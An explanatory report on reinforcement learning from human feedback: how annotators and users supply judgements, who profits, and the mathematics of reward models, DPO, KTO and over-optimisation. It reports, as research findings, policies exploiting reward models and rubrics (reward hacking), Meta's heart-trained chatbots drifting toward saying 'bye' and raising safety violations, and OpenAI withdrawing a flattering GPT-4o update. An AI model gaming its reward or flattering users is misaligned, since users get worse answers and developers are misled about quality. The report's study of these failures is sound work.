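# Human feedback in the training of language models: how it is gathered, who supplies it and who profits

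## What human feedback is and how it moves between people and models

Human feedback is any human judgement of a language model's output that a developer uses to train the model or to choose between versions of it. A language model is a program that produces text a fragment at a time, and chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini run on one. Some judgements come from users, who press a thumbs-down button or pick the better of two answers while using a chatbot for their own purposes, usually without pay. Others come from annotators, whom companies pay to write, compare, correct or grade answers. The best-known way to use these judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the developer trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a learned measure of human preference.

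### From predicting text to earning a score

Training begins without human judgements. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, has it guess each next fragment, and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right guess more likely. The model becomes very good at continuing text, but answering a request is a different skill. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes an example selected to show the difference. The researchers asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more writing assignments, such as to write a story about a child who wants to know everything about the games of the gods. That is a reasonable guess at what might come next on a web page of writing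 exercises, but it is useless as a reply.

The next stage is imitation, which developers call supervised fine-tuning. Annotators write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to predict those answers in the same way it earlier learned to predict web pages.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because nobody shows the model what to write, its answers can become better than any of the annotators' examples. What the model learns now depends on where the scores come from.

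### Why developers needed people

A program can score some tasks, for example by checking whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. Developers rely heavily on these automatic checks, which they call verifiable rewards. But no one has a formula for a good condolence letter or a clear explanation of a mortgage. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* holds that capturing complex human values in a single function is effectively impossible. The case for human feedback requires only that no one has written a formula for scoring tasks like these, while almost anyone can read two condolence letters and say which is better.

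The founding experiments drew on this asymmetry between recognising a good result and producing or specifying one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari video games, not language. They illustrated the problem with a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its score would have to be calculated from its sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to reward behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. Nor can a person demonstrate the movement if the robot's body is too unlike a human one.

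A person could simply watch the robot and score it, except that reinforcement learning consumes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The team's answer was to collect a modest number of human choices, train a second model to predict those choices, and let the second model do the scoring. Developers now call this second model a reward model. (The next section gives its mathematics.)

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and marked the better clip, taking three to five seconds over each choice. With 700 such comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Results on the Atari games varied more, and even with 5,500 comparisons they ranged from better than ordinary training to a failure to clear the first level of one game. The researchers also taught a simulated robot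 to do repeated backflips, a behaviour with no ready-made score, in under an hour from 900 comparisons that they judged themselves. They estimated the human labour for about 5,000 comparisons at roughly $36, at the US minimum wage.

When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it kept the same rally going indefinitely. As a program trains, its behaviour changes, and it soon does things unlike anything a person has judged. People therefore have to keep judging its behaviour throughout training, which is the basic reason feedback runs in a loop.

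### What a judgement looks like

Suppose a user pastes a friend's emailed dinner invitation into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply. People can give several forms of feedback on this one request.

An annotator can write a reply, called a demonstration, or mark the better of two replies written by the model, which produces a preference pair. The pair records only which reply is better. As Lambert points out, both may be poor, and the model can still learn from the choice. Many interfaces ask how much better one reply is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but in the early work that used an eight-step scale, the developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before training.

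A binary reaction is a thumbs up or down on a single reply. It takes a second to give but doesn't tell the developer the reason. A written correction does, for example by saying that the line about being free next weekend should be removed because the user never said so. OpenAI's instructions to its annotators in 2022 warned against almost exactly this kind of invention. A rubric is a written list of criteria that someone uses to grade the reply. For the dinner email, the criteria might be that the reply gives the answer the user wanted, stays under a hundred words, and includes only facts the user provided. The annotators whom Ouyang and colleagues hired did something close to this when they answered yes-or-no questions about each output, such as whether it gave harmful advice, although the reward model learned from rankings.

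The most informative forms of feedback also cost the most to produce. Annotators therefore produce nearly all the demonstrations and rubrics, while users mainly leave user signals, this report's term for actions in a product, such as a click, an edit or a complaint, that a developer can read as a judgement. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a newsletter post from the weeks after ChatGPT appeared, gave a rough, early ranking that put paid, direct comment on a model's outputs above signals from ordinary use, and observed that higher-quality feedback was scarcer.

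### Once round the loop

Companies publish little about how they gather feedback today. Lambert calls it one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, the 2022 family of models that brought RLHF to general instructions, is old but unusual in describing every step.

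To start the loop, OpenAI had annotators write requests as well as answers, because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions, which it handled badly. The demonstration data eventually covered 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 of them from annotators. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT model on part of this data and released it on the Playground, a web page where customers could try its models.

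OpenAI kept the prompts that customers typed into the model, and told them in a recurring notice that it could use their data to train further models. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and filtered out personal information. They did not use prompts from customers who had built OpenAI's models into their own products.

OpenAI next collected paid judgements from about 40 contractors it had hired through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages annotators and sells their work to AI developers). A screening test measured, among other things, how often candidates agreed with the researchers about sensitive content and the ranking of answers. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers from OpenAI's models. The training set for the reward model held 33,207 prompts,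 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from annotators. Four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs before ties are removed.

The reward model learned from these pairs. OpenAI then ran reinforcement learning on 31,144 customer prompts, with the reward model, rather than people, scoring the answers. The new model went to customers, whose use of it could supply the next set of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues write that the comparison and reinforcement steps "can be iterated continuously", but add that most of their comparisons came from models that had so far only been trained to imitate demonstrations. InstructGPT went through roughly one full cycle and the start of a second.

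It still worked well. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. These annotators were the same kind of people whose preferences the model was trained on, and the requests came from the same kind of customer. But contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had learned more than the habits of the forty people who supplied that data.

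In this version of the loop, the model was trained on customers' prompts, and contractors working as annotators decided what counted as a good answer. Products have since begun asking users to judge answers too. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are common. According to Lambert, some products use these choices to train the next model, while others use them only to compare existing models. Users can't tell how their own choices are used.

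Developers who pay for feedback collect it in repeated rounds, as the Pong result would suggest, because they want judgements on answers from the current version of their own model or a closely related one. A typical contract with a vendor might run for six weeks, with a new batch of comparisons each week, and Meta collected feedback for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages. Some developers employ annotators directly. Many teams also use AI feedback, in which a model does the judging, and the mix of human and machine judgement behind the latest models is not public.

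### What each party gives and gets

Four parties take part in the loop, and they bring very different things to it.

Users supply prompts and reactions. In return they can use the chatbot, free or by subscription, and may get a better one later. Everyone gets that improvement, including people who contributed nothing, so it is hard to regard it as compensation for any particular click.

Annotators provide their time and, increasingly, expertise in exchange for wages. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT contractors anonymously, and 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that the pay was fair. The contractors were a small team in close daily contact with the researchers, and fewer than half of them replied, so the survey is weak evidence about the annotation industry as a whole.

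Data vendors supply developers with workers on demand. They recruit and schedule the workers, deliver the batches, and earn the difference between what the developer pays and what the work costs them. They also have some leverage over developers. Lambert describes a market short of supply, in which vendors favour big spenders and famous names, and developers must book work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Even a small contract can cost about $500,000, compared with the $36 of 2017.

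Developers supply the money, the models and the instructions, and they get a product to sell. OpenAI changed its instructions while developing InstructGPT. It told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when gathering training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could correctly have chosen one of two answers under the first instructions and the other under the second. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to the preferences of their annotators and of themselves as researchers, and did not claim that either group was the right source. They also noted that a business customer may prefer a model that keeps people on its platform for longer than they would choose.

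### From forty contractors to a billion users

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same year as the InstructGPT paper. CTV News reported that it had 900 million weekly users by late February 2026, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gave the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported that milestone in August, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reported Alphabet's confirmation in October. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because a monthly count includes people who open an app only once that month.

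They are also counts of users, not contributors. Many people never touch a feedback button, and some have settings or contracts that keep their conversations out of training. But if even one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users clicked thumbs up or down once, the company would collect 1.2 million reactions in a week, about as many as the maximum number of preference pairs in the whole InstructGPT training set. Each reaction would carry far less information than a contractor's ranking of nine answers.

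## How a judgement changes the model

The developer has to turn a judgement into a number before it can change a model, whether it comes from a passing click or a contractor's careful ranking. In RLHF, a reward model produces the number, and the developer uses its scores to adjust the policy. "Policy" is researchers' term for the language model under training when they treat it as a set of probabilities over possible answers.

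### From choices to scores

Return to the dinner invitation. The model has written two replies, A and B, and an annotator prefers A. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

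The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into a probability. Here z is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, z is 0.8, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 69%.

The developer then compares this prediction with what the person did. The measure of error, or loss, is the one that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give in their account of the standard method (log here is the natural logarithm):

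loss = −log P(the reply the person chose)

The annotator chose A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had the annotator chosen B, it would have been −log 0.31, or 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all the pairs, which here means widening A's lead. The strength of the push equals the probability the reward model gave the rejected response. That is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 0.69 if they pick B, so a surprising judgement changes the reward model more than an expected one.

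The reward model is usually a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number. In a test for InstructGPT, reward models predicted only about 72% of the choices of annotators who had supplied their training data, and about 70% of the choices of other annotators.

Only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 5 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 1.2 alone doesn't show that a reply is good. The difference also reflects how much people agree. Suppose the developer asks 100 people and 69 of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when A's score is 0.8 higher than B's. But the difference would be the same whether all 100 people slightly preferred A but wavered, or 69 firmly wanted A and 31 firmly wanted B. With one choice from each person, the data can't distinguish these cases.

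### From scores to a changed model

Training the policy to score as highly as possible causes two problems. Like the Pong program, the policy soon produces outputs unlike any that people have judged, and the reward model is unreliable on them. Its outputs also lose their variety. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers, that two common reinforcement learning methods eventually put all the probability on one answer if nothing constrains them.

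Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is normally the one that has learned to imitate demonstrations. The policy's objective becomes:

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the average log of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its starting probability, weighted by the new probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities have not changed. The number β sets how large a penalty the model receives for a given divergence.

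Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, and β is 0.5. An unchanged policy has an expected reward of 0.80 and no penalty. A policy that always writes A has a reward of 1.20, but its divergence from the starting model is log 2, or 0.69, and half of that is subtracted as a penalty, leaving 0.85. The best policy writes A 83% of the time. Its expected reward is 1.07 and its penalty is 0.12, leaving 0.95.

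The 83% comes from a general solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to each answer's probability, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, and set the result to zero. The log of an answer's new probability then equals the log of its starting probability, plus r/β, plus a constant. In other words:

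new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is 1

At β = 1 the multipliers for A and B are 3.32 and 1.49, so A gets 69% of the probability. At β = 0.5 they are 11.0 and 2.2, and A gets 83%. At β = 0.1 they are about 163,000 and 55, and A gets more than 99.9%.

### What this does to a divided public

At β = 1, the policy writes A as often as people prefer it. With a smaller β, it writes the more popular answer more often than people prefer it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that, with two possible answers, training in effect raises each answer's share of public support to the power 1/β. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. The table gives the resulting probability of A when the starting model is equally likely to write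 either answer.

| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 69% | 69% | 83% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

At β = 0.01, even a 51–49 split among annotators becomes a 98–2 split in the model's answers. Training can therefore make a model answer almost uniformly where the public is divided, even if every annotator was honest and the reward model learned their choices perfectly.

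Sometimes everybody wants the majority view amplified. As Rafailov and colleagues observe, half the population may believe some misconception, but nobody wants a model to repeat it in half its answers. Amplifying the majority also helps when the minority votes are slips, because the majority outvotes them. It is much harder to defend on a question such as how best to reduce income inequality, an example from Slocum and colleagues. They also saw answers narrow on trivial matters. When they asked a model trained on preference pairs for short stories about a doctor, it kept giving her the same name.

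Their remedy splits the penalty into two parts with separate weights, one for keeping answers varied and one for staying close to the starting model. If the variety weight is 1 and the starting model gives every answer equal probability, the trained model produces answers in the same proportions as the public prefers them. Quality fell at that weight, and their best results came from intermediate settings. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a related remedy that also adds a reward for variety to the training objective.

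The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training only approximates. That result also depends on the starting model. In the worked example at β = 0.1, B would remain likelier than A if the starting model wrote it more than about 3,000 times as often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that whether the ideal policy is narrower than human answers depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers chosen for comparison. Uniformity is therefore a strong tendency at the usual settings, but not mathematically certain.

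### Reaching the target

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because rescaling would require scoring every possible answer. Developers have several workarounds, all of which can start from the same preference pairs.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, works by trial and error. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty. If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write that answer, the penalty at β = 0.1 is 0.07. The program makes the answer more likely if the result is higher than expected and less likely if it is lower. It also limits each update by ignoring any further gain once an answer's probability has moved a set distance from its value under the previous version of the policy. PPO is slow and often unstable. In GRPO, a related method common in recent work, the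 policy writes several answers to each prompt and the program compares each score with the group's average.

In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a request, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model itself doesn't change, but the distribution of answers that users get shifts by a divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N. This is 1.8 for 16 answers and only about 10 for 60,000, so a large shift requires a very large number of answers. The developer avoids a training run but has to generate N answers for every request.

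Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution above to express an answer's score in terms of the policy itself. The score is β times the log of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its starting probability, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so a developer can put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the pairs. In the worked example at β = 0.5, moving A from 50% to 83% and B from 50% to 17% implies a lead of 0.8 for A, the same as before. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO and was much simpler to run. But basic DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which go out of date as the policy changes. In an online version, the current policy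 writes new pairs for a judge to compare.

### Thumbs and rubrics

A thumbs-down on a single reply isn't paired with another reply, so the Bradley-Terry loss can't use it. One solution is to train a reward model to predict the reaction, as Meta did with heart reactions. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy directly instead. It takes the log of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its starting probability, and compares this with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has moved in general. Training pushes the log ratio above the reference point for a thumbs-up and below it for a thumbs-down. Making every reply more likely doesn't help, because the reference point rises too.

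Approvals and complaints rarely come in equal numbers, so the method weights them differently. When there is one approval for every ten complaints, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each approval 10 to 15 times as heavily as a complaint. In one test they kept only one reply per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The resulting model beat a set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. But the researchers made these yes/no labels by splitting up preference data, and a user's stray click may be a much worse guide than a label taken from a careful comparison.

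*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, turns a rubric into a score by adding up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets and dividing by the total weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. For the dinner email, suppose that giving the answer the user wanted is essential, staying under a hundred words is important, and inventing facts is the pitfall. A short reply that gives the right answer but invents a free weekend scores 1.7 out of 2.6, or 0.65. This score replaces the reward model's score in reinforcement learning. An automatic check is in effect a rubric with one criterion.

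In these experiments a language model did the checking, and language models wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers. A variant in which the checker read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark out of ten did better than the weighted sum. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this variant scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on an overall mark without a rubric. The human contribution still mattered, because in a separate comparison, rubrics written without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 32.0%, against 35.9% for rubrics written with them and 34.8% for rubrics written by people.

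### When a higher score means a worse answer

Every method so far raises a score that stands in for human judgement, and optimising that score too hard eventually makes the answers worse by human judgement itself. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect, called over-optimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the answers with the gold one.

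The learned score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model and a and b are fitted constants. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gold score is back where it started. Larger reward models and more comparisons made b smaller or the peak higher. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

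Part of the explanation is selection. A learned score combines true quality with error, so picking the answer with the highest score partly selects for error. If quality and error vary equally and follow bell curves, only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. This alone would slow the improvement but not reverse it. As Gao and colleagues note, a fall in quality requires something more. For example, errors might grow as answers become less like those that people judged.

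The 2022 work left a practical question open, namely how far a developer can safely push with a given amount of feedback. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and more data helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

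√(the smaller of log M and K)

While K, the policy's distance from the original model, is below log M, where M is the amount of feedback data, the penalty on that distance limits improvement and more data adds little. Once K passes log M, the policy can gain nothing more from the feedback, and moving it further may make it worse. A developer should therefore let the policy move further as the data grows, but only in proportion to log M.

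To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M only 57%. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. Returns diminish quickly under this rule, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by 40% and another tenfold increase adds 9%. This matters to a company that buys comparisons by the batch. However, the gold standard was again a model, and the team selected or reweighted sampled answers without training a policy.

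The rule also assumes that someone chooses the pairs in advance, but developers who collect feedback in rounds can aim new comparisons at whatever the policy has started to do. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports a controlled simulation in which over-optimisation tended to shrink over successive rounds, as the retrained reward models came closer to the true preferences. With some ways of restarting the policy between rounds, however, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

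The penalty on divergence gives less protection than its place in the objective suggests. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that a few answers get wildly inflated scores. Giving such an answer a small probability barely increases divergence but can dominate the expected reward. Removing the reward model doesn't help either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

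Rubrics are easier to inspect than a learned score, but a policy can exploit them too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a trained model with the model it started from. The trained model won when strong language models graded by the rubric but lost when they judged the answers as a whole. It met the listed criteria but got worse at things the list left out, such as being concise. Better checking of the criteria reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to limit the same problem by leaving out criteria at random during training. It tracks the problem by having a second, stronger model regrade the answers every 20 training steps.

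A more accurate judge may not solve these problems. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing. Their gold standard was a larger model trained on Reddit votes on stories. Judges that wrote out their reasoning before a verdict were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained by the judge that answered at once reached the higher gold rating. Those policies lost an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, on a rating scale like the one used in chess, while the policies trained by reasoning judges lost 130. Even among the reasoning judges, an early version that was 79% accurate trained a better policy than a later one that was 82% accurate.

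The two kinds of judge had been trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare the finished stories, there was no clear winner. In a separate test of five values of β, the smallest, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating, so the usual advice to keep the policy close to its starting point didn't hold there. High ratings did not guarantee variety. In one run with a judge that answered at once, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak opened with the same line.

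## How use of a product becomes training data

A contractor who ranks nine answers for OpenAI knows that their job is to judge them, but someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord wants to keep their flat, and any judgement they give is a by-product. The developer has to decide which of the user's actions to treat as judgements, and what each one was a judgement of.

| User signal | What it might measure | Who or what is missing |
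|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Strong approval or annoyance | People with mild feelings either way |
| Heart or other emoji | Warmth, thanks, a pleasant end to a chat | People doing brisk factual work |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer looks better on a quick read | People who skip the question, and faults that show up later |
| Regenerated answer | Disappointment, or curiosity about what else the model might write | People who give up after the first answer |
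| Edit to the model's text | The gap between the answer and the need | People who copy the text out and edit it elsewhere |
| Accepted code | Code that looked useful at that moment | Bugs that appear next week |
| Complaint in the next message | A particular fault | People who leave without a word, or can't tell that the answer is wrong |
| Return visit | Value, habit, or the lack of an alternative | Everyone who left, and any clue about which answer mattered |

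The gaps in the right-hand column cause selection bias, which more data doesn't correct. Suppose a plain style of answer satisfies 80% of users and a gushing style satisfies 60%. If satisfied users put a heart on one in a thousand plain answers and three in a thousand gushing ones, the plain style collects 0.8 hearts per thousand answers and the gushing style 1.8. A model trained on hearts therefore learns to gush. Having ten times as many users would make these rates more precise but wouldn't change which style gets more hearts.

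Complaints are far more common than clicks, though estimates of how common vary widely. Three teams have counted them in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their logs. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages, and it classed 17% as criticism, 1% as praise and 82% as giving no explicit verdict. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, counted any second attempt that refines or clarifies the request, and found one in about 36% of follow-ups. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the second messages, counting rephrased requests and requests for missing detail. The best automatic classifier they tried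 caught only 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback.

So the amount of feedback in a chat log depends heavily on what the reader counts as feedback, but the teams agree that praise is scarce. People close the window both when they are satisfied and when they have given up, and the log looks the same in either case.

### Training on hearts

Meta has published an unusually full account of training on clicks, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of Meta AI, the company's chatbot, can press and hold a message to attach a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and connected with long-term satisfaction. To test the connection, they looked at which new users were still active in their second week, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts each had sent on the first day. Hearts were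 more strongly associated with staying than thumbs-up were, and thumbs-down were associated with leaving.

That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who already likes the product will both click hearts and come back, even if none of the answers they marked with a heart influenced their return.

Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. Hearts are concentrated in companionable chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to close a conversation. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, each with up to ten turns of history, the latest prompt, the answer, and a 1 for a heart or a 0 for none. They included 100,000 hearts, so hearts made up 10% of the data instead of 0.1%. A 0 can mean that the user hated the answer, or that they never discovered they could react by holding down a message.

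A reward model with 8 billion parameters learned to estimate the chance that an answer would get a heart. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it ranked the first higher about 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Hearts don't come in preference pairs, which might have reduced accuracy, so the team separately tested the effect on an older set of pairs. Discarding one answer from each pair lowered the resulting reward model's accuracy by only 3%.

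The team also checked whether the scores predicted what users would do. They ran ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average predicted chance of a heart had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version brought in an A/B test. Ten versions is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval still runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99. Meta can therefore make good forecasts of hearts before it releases a model, but this doesn't mean it can forecast satisfaction. Han and colleagues warn that the score, used alone, would mostly capture a positive tone.

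They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both learned from annotators' judgements. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The policy generated four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting point. Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

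| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is 280 extra hearts per million prompts, with a confidence interval from 19% to 37%. The 9.7% gain is 97 extra hearts per million, and its interval starts at 0.7%. Han and colleagues calculated both intervals as if every prompt were independent, but they randomised users rather than prompts, and one user can leave dozens of hearts. The true intervals are probably wider, so the smaller gain could be luck, though the larger one probably isn't.

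The paper reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% at the lower and higher weights, but only differences between reward scores are meaningful. If the scores kept the scale of the Bradley-Terry training, a gap of 0.07 means that an annotator would choose the baseline's answer about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 about 56%. The loss is small at the lower weight but significant at the higher one. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point at both weights. The heart model sometimes gave refusals lower scores, even when refusing was appropriate, because people seldom reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

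The retrained chatbots were bubblier and used more exclamation marks, but this change was mild compared with the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The chatbots also said goodbye more often, because messages containing "bye" in the training data had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. One heart-trained version answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight replied to a user's gibberish with "Bye!" turn after turn. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta had chosen the heart because it correlated with users returning, but the model learned to earn hearts by ending conversations. The paper doesn't report whether users came back.

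Another Meta team, Jin and colleagues, found nearly the opposite preference among WildChat users. They had a model summarise the preferences of 5,000 users, of whom 84.5% seemed to want serious, formal answers and 4.9% casual, friendly ones. WildChat's users aren't Meta AI's users, so both results may be right, and a developer who chooses a feedback signal also chooses whose preferences it reflects.

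### Learning from what users write

Several methods try to use the reasons that users give in their own words, which a heart leaves out.

Jin and colleagues built preference pairs in two ways. When a WildChat user asked for a change, the researchers had the model rewrite its earlier answer in light of the user's message, then marked the rewrite as preferred over the original. For requests with no follow-up, the model wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the best and the worst using a short profile of the user, which a language model had written from the user's past chats. Both methods then used DPO to train on the pairs.

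The team compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers, using OpenAI's o3 model as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on rewrites and 51.3% after training with profiles. Ten human participants preferred the retrained models to the original Llama in about 73% of cases.

The users' feedback added about 6 points of the 19.5-point gain. The team ran a control in which the model wrote its second attempt without seeing the complaint or its own first answer, and that version won 46.3%, so the other 14 points or so required only the user's request. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test not tailored to any particular user, the feedback added half a point after a correction for answer length.

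The feedback also needed heavy filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without the filters, the method gained only 2.5 points on the user test. Developers typically train such reward models on preference pairs, so the free data became useful only after being filtered with the help of older, more deliberate judgements. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount of data from ten users.

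Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites, labels and reward models. They run the model over an existing answer twice, once as normal and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. Each fragment of the answer then has two probabilities, and training pushes the fragment up or down according to the log of their ratio:

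log [ P(fragment, given the conversation and the user's next message) / P(fragment, given the conversation) ]

In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or no. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects. When the objection is included in the model's context, the words after "YES" become less likely. If, for illustration, the probability of "water" fell from 40% to 2%, the log ratio would be −3.0, and training would make the model less likely to write "water" there.

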